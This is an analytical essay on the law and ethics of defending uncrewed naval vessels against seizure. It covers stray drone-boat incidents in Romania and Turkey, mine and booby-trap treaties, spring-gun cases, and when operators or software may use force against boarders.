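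Nobody was hurt and the port suffered little damage, but the margin was small. The boat lay in the port for more than four hours, and on this timeline the Romanians knew about the schedule for only the last 33 minutes. *Maritime drone explodes in Romania's Constanța Port, no injuries reported* (Romania Insider, 2026) reports that specialists were still assessing and securing the boat when it exploded. Sources give conflicting accounts of the warning. *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania's Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (Ernst, 2026) cites a government chronology in which Ukraine confirmed the loss of four boats at around 06:20, after the Romanians had asked. Ernst also reports that the public alert telling people to avoid the coast came almost an hour after the explosion.

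This boat can't have drifted all the way, although officials described the boats as drifting. Even if the Ukrainians lost contact at noon, it covered about 250 kilometres in a little over 18 hours, an average of more than 13 kilometres an hour. No current in the Black Sea is nearly that fast, so the engine was probably running for much of the journey. An owner who sets a timer on such a boat cannot assume it will explode near where contact was lost.

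Romania's defence minister has asked Ukraine to program all its naval drones to destroy themselves in a safe area, away from Romanian waters, if they stray. This is a sensible request, but it works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy who jams the radio link may be jamming or spoofing the navigation signals too. Other vessels may also be nearby on the open sea, and crews of commercial ships reported seeing two of the four explosions.

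#### The armed boat on a Turkish beach

A boat that fails to destroy itself can also endanger bystanders. On 20 March 2026 an armed uncrewed boat washed ashore in the Ünye district of Ordu province, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, where local people found it. Yaylali (2026) identifies it as an AEGIR-W, made by the American company Sierra Nevada Corporation. The design is less than ten metres long and can carry up to 300 kilograms and run under remote control or fully autonomously.

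Turkish navy bomb-disposal specialists examined the boat the next day. They found it still operational with a warhead aboard, so the authorities had it towed about four kilometres out to sea and blown up. Yaylali does not say who had been operating it.

Five out-of-control naval surface drones have been found on Turkish shores in the roughly six months since September 2025. The first four belonged to Ukraine's Magura family, and fishermen found one loaded with explosives, according to TWZ's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* (2025). That is a lot for one neutral country's coast, and the count leaves out boats that sank or came ashore elsewhere.

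Either the AEGIR-W had no self-destruct device or the device failed. A reliable one might have spared the people of Ünye a live warhead, if it had gone off far out at sea. If the boat had carried a device triggered by handling, the most likely victims would have been the people who found it and the specialists who came to make it safe. Towing the boat away, as Turkey did, would also have been much more dangerous.

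### Devices set off by the boarder

There seems to be no public evidence that any named uncrewed submarine carries a weapon for use against boarders. Anduril expected Dive-LDs to be captured, but its founder, Luckey, mentioned no such weapon in the post that Binnie quotes, and Iranian forces lifted one out of the water without any reported injury.

Some uncrewed submarines can carry other kinds of weapons. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reports that the British XV Excalibur has test-fired a heavyweight torpedo off Scotland, a first for an uncrewed Royal Navy submarine. A heavyweight torpedo is for sinking ships and submarines and is no use against a diver holding on to the hull.

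The evidence for surface boats is only slightly stronger. A device triggered by boarders could have caused the deaths at Novorossiysk, but so could a timer or an accident. Secrecy could explain the lack of public evidence, although an owner who wanted to deter boarders would have good reason to publicise the device.

### What the weapons treaties prohibit

Three treaties on mines and booby-traps bear on these defences. Their drafters were not thinking of uncrewed vessels, so applying them takes some interpretation.

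| Treaty | What it covers | Where it applies | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Limits mines, booby-traps and some explosives set off remotely or by timer | On land, including beaches | The United States, Russia, China, Ukraine, Britain, Turkey and Romania, among others; not Iran |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Bans munitions designed for a person to set off | Mainly on land; doubtful aboard a vessel | About 160 states, including Britain, Australia, Turkey and Romania; not the United States, Russia, China or Iran |
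| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Limits drifting contact mines, and torpedoes that stay live after missing | At sea | The United States and Britain, among others; not Russia |

#### Amended Protocol II

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons its members consider especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its Amended Protocol II defines a booby-trap as something designed or adapted to kill or injure that "functions unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object", or when the person does something that seems safe.

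A charge that explodes when somebody opens the hatch of a survey submersible fits this definition well. If the owner chose a trigger that works only when a person is within reach, it is a weak defence to say that the charge is meant to destroy electronics and not to injure anyone. There is a better argument for platform C, because a vessel visibly carrying missiles doesn't look harmless. Clear warnings on the hull would also make an explosion less unexpected, but a fisherman may not be able to read them at night on a hull that has spent months in salt water.

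The protocol restricts booby-traps but does not ban them altogether. It forbids anyone to direct them at civilians or use them indiscriminately, and requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians. It also bans attaching them to certain things, such as toys, food, medical equipment and the dead, and bans harmless-looking portable objects built specifically to contain explosives. A small glider made to explode when someone picks it up might break that last rule. In towns and other places full of civilians, away from ground fighting, the protocol allows booby-traps only on or close to a military objective, or with measures such as sentries, warnings or fences.

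These rules cover use on land and expressly exclude anti-ship mines at sea. An army that fitted an uncrewed ground vehicle with a device triggered by boarding would have to obey them, but a navy that fitted the same device to a boat could argue that they do not apply. If the boat then washed up on a beach, as the AEGIR-W did, it is unclear whether its owner would have "used" a booby-trap on land, because nobody meant the boat to go there. However, after five such arrivals in Turkey, an owner operating boats in the Black Sea could hardly claim that another was unforeseeable.

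#### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty is stricter. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and capable of injuring or killing people. Its members may not use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer such mines in any circumstances. Whether a munition is banned depends on what sets it off. Members may keep Claymores, which spray fragments in one direction, as long as a soldier fires them, but a Claymore rigged with a tripwire is a banned mine.

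By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could not avoid the ban by replacing the tripwire with a camera and software. If the software detects a person on deck and fires the charge without an operator's approval, a person's presence has still caused the explosion, even if the manufacturer calls the system an automatic self-destruct.

The treaty has an exception for anti-handling devices, which protect a mine by going off when someone tampers with it or deliberately disturbs it. A mine designed for a vehicle to set off does not become an anti-personnel mine because it has one. The exception covers only devices that protect mines. An uncrewed survey submersible or patrol boat is not a mine, so the exception does not cover a boarder-triggered device on it, even though the device does much the same job.

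The owner's better argument is that a device inside a floating hull does not easily fit the treaty's definition of a mine as a munition placed "under, on or near the ground or other surface area". The definition fits a device inside a parked ground vehicle fairly well. No court has decided the point. A cautious member would assume that the ban applies, particularly if its boats could come ashore.

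Ukraine's position is disputed. It joined the treaty but announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty does not mention suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which were not at war, have withdrawn since December 2025, so the treaty now binds fewer of the states that expect to fight Russia.

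#### The 1907 rule on drifting mines

The closest treaty rule at sea is in the much older Hague Convention VIII, which forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control. It also forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. The convention applies only if every state in the war has joined it. Russia never did, so it does not govern the war in the Black Sea as a treaty, but many governments and naval manuals treat its main rules as customary law.

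The convention was written to prevent stray live weapons from killing people who have nothing to do with the war. An explosive boat that has lost contact poses that danger, though it is neither a contact mine nor, strictly speaking, a torpedo. By that standard the boats in the two Black Sea cases performed badly. The one at Constanța was live for at least 16 hours after the Ukrainians lost control of it, and the one at Ünye was still live when the Turkish navy inspected it. A self-destruct can serve the rule's purpose only if it operates soon after contact is lost and far from other people.

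#### Why the trigger matters

Suppose armed men board an uncrewed vessel during a war. An operator sees their uniforms, warns them, and orders the vessel blown up. That is an attack on enemy forces, and a court could judge it by what the operator knew at the time. In peacetime, the operator would have to justify the same order as self-defence, and could at least consider whether that justification existed.

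If the charge is connected to a hatch instead, it will explode whether commandos, a salvage crew or the owner's technicians open the hatch. Nobody can stop it from exploding if the boarders surrender, or if the war ends while the vessel is still adrift. This is why the Mine Ban Treaty forbids triggers set off by the victim but not those fired by an operator, even when the explosive is identical.

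The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover a timer, because touching the boat does not set it off. But like a mine, a timer goes off regardless of who is nearby. At Constanța, a timer that no treaty clearly prohibited could have killed the specialists trying to protect the port.

The commanded self-destruct is the easiest of the three to justify, but it needs a working link, which captors have good reason to jam before they board. An owner who insists on a human command must therefore accept that the enemy will capture some platforms intact. Setting the charge to go off automatically whenever the link fails would avoid that, but it would lead to more explosions like the one at Constanța.

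## Whether people may be harmed to protect a machine

Sailors may shoot at people storming their ship if the boarders wrongfully threaten the sailors' lives and less force would not stop them. Boarding an empty platform puts nobody's life in danger, so this argument for shooting lacks its main premise.

The owner might instead try to justify harming boarders by citing the machine's value, the secrets or weapons aboard, the need to deter later seizures, or the boarders' status as enemy combatants. A legal right of self-defence would not settle the question because, as Sparrow and Lucas point out, a lawful act can still be wrong.

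### Protecting property

1. An owner may use force to stop a theft.
2. People who seize a platform in peacetime are stealing it.
3. So the owner may use force against them.

This is a good argument for mild force but a poor one for force that could maim or kill. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, write that the force an owner may use depends on the kind of intrusion and how much the intruder resists. According to Getzler (2006), in *Use of Force in Protecting Property*, a person may push away a purse-snatcher or shove a door shut on a housebreaker, but someone who shoots a burglar dead without believing they are in danger may be guilty of murder or a lesser homicide.

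The owner could reply that a naval craft is unlike a purse because sailors may depend on it. If a captor takes a submersible that was about to survey a minefield, a ship may later hit a mine. Sparrow and Lucas make a similar point when they discuss how much risk an uncrewed vessel should run to avoid attacking the wrong people. They note that losing the vessel could endanger friendly forces relying on it. But then the sailors' lives justify the force, and the machine's price is irrelevant. This justification would not apply if the navy could send a spare submersible.

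### Force set in advance: the spring-gun cases

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to shoot whoever disturbs it while its owner is away. It is the closest parallel in ordinary law to a device on an unattended boat that is triggered when someone boards.

In *Bird v Holbrook*, an English case of 1828, the owner of a walled garden had set a spring gun after thieves took flowers and roots worth at least £20. Its wires ran across the paths to the tulip beds. The gun shot a man who came in to fetch a stray peafowl and did not know it was there. The man won his case. Justice Burrough reasoned that the owner could not even have detained this trespasser if he had been present, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

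The best-known American case, *Katko v. Briney*, concerns an uninhabited Iowa farmhouse that intruders had broken into for about ten years. In 1967 its owners, Edward and Bertha Briney, hid a shotgun in a bedroom and wired it to fire when the door was opened. They posted no warning. Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and fruit jars to steal, opened the door, and the shot badly wounded his leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the award. Chief Justice Moore (1971) relied on a textbook rule that a spring gun is justifiable only against someone the owner could lawfully have injured in the same way if present.

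This rule does not rule out force against an intruder who endangers human life. One judge dissented, partly because the Brineys said they had only wanted to frighten intruders and the jury had received no clear instruction about their intent. The verdict caused a public outcry, and critics proposed a law to allow deadly force in defence of property.

In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) asks whether an owner could use robots to injure thieves. Under Moore's rule, the type of mechanism makes no difference, so the robot may do only what its owner would have been allowed to do in person.

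To apply this rule to an uncrewed boat, we have to imagine a sailor on its deck whom nobody can hurt. A sailor in danger could shoot in self-defence, but an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to defend. In peacetime, the invulnerable sailor could shout at people who came to steal a camera and perhaps push them away, but he could not shoot them, so a built-in device may not shoot them either.

The analogy does not hold in war, where a soldier may shoot enemy soldiers who are not threatening anyone at that moment. Even the invulnerable sailor could therefore fire on uniformed boarders. The owner also has no police to call. Getzler adds that the legal and ethical issues change when the property is collective, and that private law gives only limited guidance about what states may do.

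But the spring-gun cases also show who gets hurt. The earlier victims Moore lists include a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop and a boy at a chili stand. This part of the analogy still holds in war, because a tripwire is no better at recognising the people its owner may shoot, even though there are more of them.

### Secrets on which other lives depend

1. If the boarders get certain information, their side will use it to kill people.
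2. It is permissible to use deadly force to prevent those deaths if nothing gentler would work.
3. So the owner may use deadly force to keep the boarders from the information.

The U-boat captures make the first premise believable. A German sailor who had shot the men taking the codebooks from U-559 might have saved other German crews. (Whether those crews deserved saving, given the war they were fighting, is another matter.)

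The main difficulty is that the boarders are several steps away from any killing. Somebody still has to read the information, work out how to use it and decide to attack. The owner can interrupt this process without hurting the boarders, by erasing the keys or changing them on every other platform.

Suppose that stolen keys would create a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills 50 sailors, or five deaths on average. Killing four boarders to prevent those deaths might seem justified. But if the owner can change the keys within an hour, and this cuts the chance of an attack to 0.2 per cent, shooting the boarders could prevent at most 0.1 deaths on average.

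A defender of force can answer that some secrets cannot be changed quickly. If a captor learns how to confuse a missile's homing system, every ship that carries the missile is less safe until engineers fix the system, which may take years. The argument for force is much stronger for such secrets, but the difficulty of changing them is also a reason not to put them on an unguarded craft.

### Keeping weapons from a captor

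1. Boarders who gain control of live weapons may use them to kill people.
2. Anyone may defend those people, by deadly force if necessary.
3. So the owner may use deadly force to stop the boarders from gaining control.

This argument is the closest to the original one because it again relies on a danger to human life, although the people at risk are not aboard. It also fits Moore's exception for intruders who endanger life.

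The danger that a captor will fire the vessel's missiles is clearer when the captor is an armed group with no missiles of its own than when it is a state. A navy that already has hundreds of missiles gains little firepower from a few more and would probably rather take them apart than fire them. In peacetime it also has no obvious wish to kill anyone. But even a state might find it useful to fire from a captured vessel, because the victims would at first blame the vessel's owner.

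The owner may also be to blame for the need to use force. Suppose I leave a loaded gun on a park bench and a stranger picks it up and aims it at a crowd. I may use force to stop him, because the people in the crowd did nothing to lose their claim to protection, but I am still to blame for creating a situation in which somebody had to be hurt. An owner who leaves missiles unguarded at sea is in much the same position.

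### Discouraging later seizures

1. If captors can take empty platforms without risk, they will take more of them, and some of these seizures will cost lives.
2. Harming boarders now would discourage later attempts.
3. It is permissible to harm these boarders in order to prevent those later losses.
4. So the owner may harm them.

The third premise is the doubtful one. It would allow the owner to injure people because of what others might do later. The boarders may also be junior sailors under orders, while the officials the owner wants to discourage are in no danger.

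An advocate of deterrence could reply that a well-publicised threat may never have to be carried out, and that people who board after a clear warning have accepted the risk. This argument favours visible defences over hidden ones, since the Brineys' shotgun could not have deterred Katko, who did not know it was there. But a conscript whose captain orders him aboard has hardly accepted the risk. Deterrence might also fail, because a captor who expects a gun can disable the boat from a distance before approaching.

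#### The American decision of June 2019

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy version of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, with a surface-to-air missile (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Why Trump Called Off a US Military Strike on Iran*). President Donald Trump considered striking three sites in response but decided against it. He said a general had told him 150 people could die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone" (DW, *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll*, 2019). In a later account, quoted by Fortune (2019), he imagined "sitting with 150 dead people" within half an hour of giving the order.

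Trump appears to have called off the retaliatory strike on Iran because he valued lives over a machine, but the evidence is mostly his own account. He wrote that he had stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due, yet he told NBC News that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air. Shear, Cooper and Schmitt wrote in *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was ‘Not Proportionate’* that it was unclear why he would have been getting the casualty information. He may also have had diplomatic reasons. According to The Algemeiner's *Trump Says He Aborted Retaliatory Strike to Spare Iranian Lives*, Iranian officials said he had sent Tehran a message through Oman, warning of an imminent attack but saying that he was against war and wanted talks.

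The strike would have been retaliation and could not have saved the aircraft, so the decision is evidence about deterrence but only weak evidence about using force during a seizure. Trump compared the 150 deaths with the aircraft already lost. Someone who favoured the strike would have compared them with the future losses it might prevent, including an attack on an aircraft with people aboard. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about whether killing 150 Iranians would have made the next attack more or less likely.

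In September 2026, when Trump was again president and the United States and Iran were at war, American forces attacked two Iranian boats to keep a Saildrone, a far cheaper craft. The price of the machine therefore explains little about why the decisions differed. The state of war and the fact that force could still save the Saildrone probably mattered more.

#### Do empty platforms invite seizure?

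An undefended uncrewed craft is a tempting target because a captor can take it without killing anyone. Some might see this as a reason for the owner to make boarding dangerous.

The owner can reply that the absence of a crew also makes a loss easier to tolerate. With no sailors killed or taken prisoner, the owner has time to protest and negotiate, which was enough to get the craft back in 2016 and 2022. If a built-in gun kills the boarders, the captor's government has to account for the deaths, and its public may demand a response. Getzler describes a similar pattern among children who snatch toys from each other, where violent reprisals soon cause far more upset than the snatching did.

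Deterrence could therefore reduce the number of seizures and still make war more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an owner loses four undefended craft a year and that each seizure has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a serious clash. The yearly risk is about 0.4 per cent. If guns reduce the seizures to one a year, but people die in that seizure and such deaths raise the chance of a clash to 5 per cent, the yearly risk is 5 per cent, more than twelve times as high. Nobody knows the real figures, but a defender of armed platforms has to claim either that deaths would make escalation only slightly more likely or that guns would stop nearly every attempt.

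Sparrow and Lucas suggest that coastal states could reasonably be more suspicious of uncrewed vessels than of crewed ones, because governments are more willing to send uncrewed vessels where they might provoke a military response. An owner who wants fewer seizures could start by sending fewer craft to such places.

### Enemy combatants in war

1. In war, combatants may attack enemy combatants who have not surrendered and are still able to fight.
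2. The boarders are such combatants.
3. So the owner's forces may attack them.

This argument does not depend on the platform's value. A sailor who may shoot enemy marines on a beach may also shoot them on the deck of a worthless boat.

The legal rule of proportionality usually covers only harm to civilians, but Sparrow and Lucas hold that the ethical principle also requires weighing the lives of combatants, even when they are lawful targets. They give the example of an attack on a base full of enemy troops who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows that the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day. They consider such an attack unethical because the deaths would achieve too little. Killing six sailors to keep a survey craft that has already erased its keys might be wrong for the same reason.

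The owner can reply that the six sailors will be back at work tomorrow, perhaps laying mines, so stopping them has military value whatever happens to the craft. This is often true during a war, but it is much less convincing during a ceasefire or if the boarders are a salvage crew hired by the enemy's navy.

Some philosophers reject the first premise, arguing that soldiers resisting an unjust attack have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, so the aggressor's forces wrong them by shooting, even if the law allows it. If that is correct, an aggressor may not morally kill people who seize its platforms. The usual reply is the practical point that both sides in a war tend to believe their cause is just, so a rule that only the just side may shoot would restrain nobody.

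#### Vessels, weapons and changed circumstances

An enemy combatant stops being a legitimate target when he surrenders. Sparrow and Lucas argue that whether a machine must be able to recognise surrender depends on whether we regard it as a vessel or a weapon. If a submarine fires a torpedo and the target then surrenders, the sinking is tragic but not a crime, because the torpedo is a weapon that the crew launched in good faith. But it is a war crime for a ship to fire on an enemy who has clearly surrendered. An armed machine that we regard as a vessel would therefore need to recognise surrender.

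They add that calling a machine a weapon is less convincing when days rather than hours pass between its launch and its attack. Platform C may be at sea for weeks, and in that time circumstances could change a good deal or the war could end.

Their article concerns attacks *by* uncrewed vessels, and they take no position on force against boarders, but much of their reasoning applies there too. Commanders must take all feasible precautions before they attack, and a precaution may be unfeasible partly because it endangers their own people. An uncrewed vessel has no crew to endanger, so it can wait, look again or ask a supervisor, including when strangers climb onto it.

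Sparrow and Lucas consider two replies. One is that the vessel has military value and should not have to risk destruction for every small gain in certainty. The other is that its loss may endanger friendly forces elsewhere. Both favour letting an autonomous vessel put its own "safety" ahead of that of the people its attacks may endanger. But in discussing sailors lost at sea, they expect it would be "tough to sell" other countries on putting a machine's safety above human lives. I suspect the same would be true of boarders, at least in peacetime.

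The two men disagree about how well software could make such judgements. Sparrow thinks proportionality requires an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future. Lucas is more hopeful, and considers the possibility of improving on human judgement an important part of the machines' promise. Software has improved enormously since they wrote in 2016, but part of the problem is missing information, which better software cannot supply. For example, a camera on a wet deck may not show whether the man with the rope is a marine.

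### Letting machines target machines

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006), the American naval engineer John Canning suggested that armed machines could avoid much of this difficulty by aiming at weapons instead of people. He thought that assigning a human operator to every armed machine would make large fleets slow and expensive, so he proposed that the machines find and destroy the enemy's weapons automatically. If a commander needed to attack a person, a human operator would take over by remote control.

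Canning imagined a machine warning an enemy that it was about to destroy the enemy's weapon, and using less-lethal devices to make him drop it. He compared this with existing systems such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. He wrote that these systems target "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". He accepted that people might still die as a secondary consequence. He also quoted a military lawyer who in many situations saw no legal difference between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it, so Canning's rule would be a restriction that the machine's owner chose to accept.

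The rule works better against missiles than against boarders. People who come to steal a submersible may bring a rope and a crane but no weapons. An owner could stretch the rule to cover the engine of the boarders' boat, but disabling it might leave them adrift in bad weather. If a boarder is carrying a rifle, no ordinary gun can reliably destroy it without harming him.

Canning also proposed that a machine under fire could attack the source of the fire, because "hostile intent is already established". If the machine is a small boat near the coast, that source will often be a person, perhaps a coastguard officer who has fired a warning shot at what he takes to be a smuggler's boat. This exception would let the machine shoot at people in the kind of confused encounter that the rest of the proposal was meant to keep it out of.

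His division of labour is still useful for platform B. Software could jam a drone hovering overhead or shoot down a missile without an operator's approval, but force aimed at people, or at a boat with people in it, would need an operator.

### Platforms A, B and C

| | Peacetime | War |
|---|---|---|
| A: unarmed survey submersible | No force that could injure anyone | Friendly forces may attack enemy boarders, but the craft is rarely worth a death; no built-in force |
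| B: patrol boat with a remotely operated gun | Warnings and mild obstruction; the gun only to protect people | An operator may fire on identified enemy boarders if stopping them has real military value |
| C: large missile-carrying vessel | Deadly force only as a last resort, to keep boarders from usable missiles | The strongest case for force against identified enemy boarders |

None of the peacetime arguments justifies hurting people over platform A. It has no weapons and does not need to carry valuable secrets. In war its captors may be legitimate targets, but a built-in weapon would also endanger the fishermen who are at least as likely to find it.

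In peacetime, the main reason to fire Platform B's gun at boarders is to stop them from using it on other people. If they could turn it on a nearby ferry, the operator might have to shoot them first. But if the operator can remotely lock or disable the gun, the ferry is safe and shooting would only protect the owner's property. A reliable lock is therefore more useful for B than permission to fire. In war the operator has more freedom to use force, but protecting a boat that has already erased its secrets and locked its gun is a poor reason to kill anyone.

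Several of the arguments apply at once on platform C. The missiles could kill many people, their design is secret and the owner can't change it quickly, and the vessel is too important to give up. If armed boarders were close to controlling a missile they could fire, and the locks were failing, even a peacetime owner could be right to use deadly force.

But the same facts are a reason not to send C out alone. If its missiles are dangerous enough to justify killing to keep them from being captured, they also justify paying for an escort. The escort's crew could warn a boarding party, block its path with their own ship and accept its surrender before anyone needed to shoot. Having people nearby would also give a captor more reason to hesitate, though a fight could kill sailors on both sides.

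One crewed ship could guard several such vessels, or stay close enough to reach them before boarders break into the missile compartment. If the owner cannot spare a ship for either role, it can put the missiles on a crewed ship instead.

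## Who decides that a seizure is under way and what to do about it

An escort's crew can see who is approaching. When an uncrewed platform is alone, either an operator has to work that out from a screen or software has to infer it from sensor readings.

Suppose a small boat 800 metres away turns towards platform B, the patrol boat with a gun, at ten knots. It will be alongside in about two and a half minutes. In that time the operator has to notice the boat, find out who is aboard, judge what they want, warn them and choose a response, perhaps while watching several other craft. The operator also needs a way to stop the response if the judgement proves wrong.

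### The steps of the decision

Software detects an approach fairly well, because radar and cameras can measure whether an object is getting closer. However, small wooden or inflatable boats reflect radar poorly, and a swimmer may not register at all. Platform A may detect nothing until something touches it.

The people approaching a platform can be hard to identify. Large ships broadcast their name and position by radio, but many small boats do not, and anyone can switch the signal off or falsify it. Flags and uniforms help in daylight. Even a certain identification may not show whether a seizure is under way. When an Iranian warship hauled two Saildrones aboard in 2022, nobody doubted that it was Iranian, but Iran said its crew was preventing an accident.

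*Inferring intent.* Harmless visitors do many of the same things as captors. They slow down, come alongside, throw a rope and sometimes climb aboard.

| Who is alongside | Why they might board | What might distinguish them from captors |
|---|---|---|
| Fishers | Their net has caught on the platform, or they are curious | Nets in the water; they leave once they are free |
| Salvors | They think it is adrift and hope for a reward | They report the find and try to reach the owner |
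| Coastguards | They want to move a hazard or enforce local law | They identify themselves, though they may also intend to keep the platform |
| Shipwrecked sailors | They need something to hold on to | No boat, or a damaged one |
| Surrendering enemies | Their own vessel is sinking, or they have stopped fighting | Raised hands, no weapons |

Most of these clues appear only after the people have reached the platform, so an operator who must decide while the people are still 300 metres away cannot use them.

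A warning helps the operator test the intent of an approaching boat's crew, but silence is weak evidence of hostility, because the crew may have no radio, speak another language or be unable to hear over their engine. The operator can ask for a signal that needs no equipment, such as raising both arms, but a crew with a broken engine still cannot turn away.

Weak evidence of a seizure is enough for the operator to alert the owner, lock the gun or move the platform away, because a mistake does little harm. Erasing the keys requires better evidence, and shooting requires much better evidence than that, because it is irreversible.

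A response may need to stop because the boarders surrender, leave or fall into the water. An operator can switch off a siren or stop firing a gun, but cannot undo an explosion. If nobody is watching, the response will continue until a rule in the software ends it, so the designers need to have thought of the right rule in advance.

### Why climbing aboard is not hostile in itself

An American Apache attack helicopter went down off the coast of Oman at about 3 a.m. on 9 June 2026, during an uneasy ceasefire with Iran. A Corsair, an uncrewed Navy boat 7.3 metres long, picked up the two crew members and carried them to a place where another helicopter could hoist them out, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). Central Command said the rescue took about two hours and that it used the Corsair because the boat was nearby and capable of the job. Novelly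 (2026), in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*, reports that the Navy had sent the boat to the region in March.

Central Command did not explain in its statement how the soldiers got aboard, but nobody was on deck to pull them in, so they probably climbed. A sensor on the boat would have detected two people coming out of the sea at night, in waters where Iranian forces had reason to want an American drone. Any device that treated weight on the deck as an attack could have injured the soldiers the boat had come to rescue.

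In a planned rescue, the operators know that soldiers are coming and could switch such a device off. They would probably have no warning of a fisherman who swims to the platform after his boat sinks, so they would not know to switch it off for him.

#### The duty of rescue

Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention (1949) requires the parties to a war to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, point out that a navy can avoid this duty by sending only uncrewed vessels that cannot rescue anyone, because it can then truthfully say that no measures were possible. They conclude that designers should give uncrewed vessels above a certain size some ability to help.

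Their case rests partly on a bargain among everyone who goes to sea. Any sailor may end up in the water and benefit enormously from rescue, while most ships rarely have to provide it. The engineers who design uncrewed vessels are outside this bargain because they have little reason to fear needing rescue themselves.

Sparrow and colleagues argue that armed uncrewed vessels can have a duty to rescue people even though nobody expects this of a torpedo, because a torpedo destroys itself when it hits, while an armed vessel stays in the area and could help. They also think there is less excuse for holding back an uncrewed vessel than a crewed one, since only equipment is at risk unless other people depend on the vessel. However, rescue equipment makes a vessel larger and more expensive, and a submersible that helps may reveal its position.

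They describe three ways a vessel can help survivors, which are to report their location, launch life rafts, or take them aboard. In 2017 they suspected that taking people aboard was beyond the available technology, and expected it to be an option only for very large vessels. The Corsair, a 7.3-metre boat, has since done a modest version of it. But its passengers were two soldiers from its own side who needed a short ride, so the rescue is not evidence that such a boat could treat the badly wounded or hold prisoners.

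Taking survivors aboard also gives them a chance to seize the vessel. Sparrow and colleagues say that designers would have to make sure survivors could not commandeer or sabotage it. The best way to do this is to let people onto the deck but keep them away from the controls. A vessel can have a ladder, a rail and some shelter from the wind, with its electronics and weapons behind locked doors.

The law fits this arrangement fairly well, because shipwrecked people keep their protection only while they refrain from hostile acts. An enemy sailor sitting on the deck of platform C is protected as a survivor, but he may become a legitimate target again if he starts breaking into the missile compartment. Even then the operator should be careful, because someone dying of cold will try any hatch to find shelter.

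### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose platform B has 500 close approaches a year, two of which are attempted seizures. Its software raises an alarm in 95 per cent of attempted seizures and 2 per cent of harmless approaches. A detector with these rates sounds rather good. The figures are invented because navies do not publish real ones.

| | Approaches a year | Alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
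| Seizures | 2 | 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 |
| Harmless visits | 498 | 498 × 0.02 ≈ 10 |
| All | 500 | about 12 |

The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore 1.9 ÷ 11.9, or 16 per cent. The detector rarely raises a false alarm on a harmless visit, but harmless visits are so much more common than seizures that false alarms outnumber real ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common seizures are. If 50 of the 500 approaches were seizures, as might happen in a war, there would be 47.5 real alarms and 9 false ones, making 84 per cent of alarms real. An owner who moves a boat from a quiet harbour to a war zone, or back again, should therefore reconsider what an alarm is allowed to set off, even if the software stays the same.

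The 95 per cent figure is also likely to fall in use. Captors who know about the detector will try to look like fishermen. They could also send harmless-looking boats to set it off until the operator stops taking its alarms seriously.

#### What follows for automatic erasure

If every alarm erased the boat's keys and software, the owner would lose them to false alarms about ten times a year. At the $500,000 per accidental erasure estimated earlier for platform B, that would cost about $5 million a year, on top of $50,000 a year for the device. If the device worked in 80 per cent of the seizures that the software detected, it would protect the secrets about 1.5 times a year. It would then be worth having only if each capture of the secrets would do more than about $3.3 million of harm.

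The owner can greatly lower the threshold by making erasure easier to reverse. If the device erased only the keys, and a technician could reload them in harbour for $5,000, the threshold would fall to about $66,000.

The device can also wait for more evidence. Suppose boarders open an inner compartment in 90 per cent of the seizures that raise an alarm, but the compartment is opened in only 1 per cent of false alarms. A device that acted only after both the alarm and the opening would act about 1.7 times a year in real seizures and once in ten years by mistake, so it would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower if salvors or the owner's technicians often opened the compartment. Waiting is reasonable because destroying a key takes a fraction of a second, so the device can still do it after the boarders have opened the compartment.

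#### What follows for automatic force

A gun that fired at every alarm would shoot at about ten harmless boats a year. If each carried three people, the gun would put about 30 fishers, coastguards and others under fire to stop two seizures. Any deaths would be irreversible, unlike the loss of backed-up data.

Better software would help, but for 95 per cent of alarms to be real, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000 harmless visits. To be confident of that rate, a tester would need to see about 15,000 harmless visits without a false alarm. This boat would take 30 years to receive that many. A fleet of 30 boats could do so in one year, but the result would apply only to the waters and kinds of visitor the fleet had met.

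A human operator faces the same base rate. If the operator checks each alarm, confirming 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly confirming 10 per cent of the false ones, only about 63 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. That is much better than 16 per cent but still a poor basis for shooting anyone. The operator's advantage is that he can keep collecting evidence by hailing the boat, looking for weapons or asking the local coastguard whether it has a patrol out. Twelve alarms a year leave plenty of time for this, so the detector is useful for alerting a person.

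### What the American directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find them, track them and time the shot.

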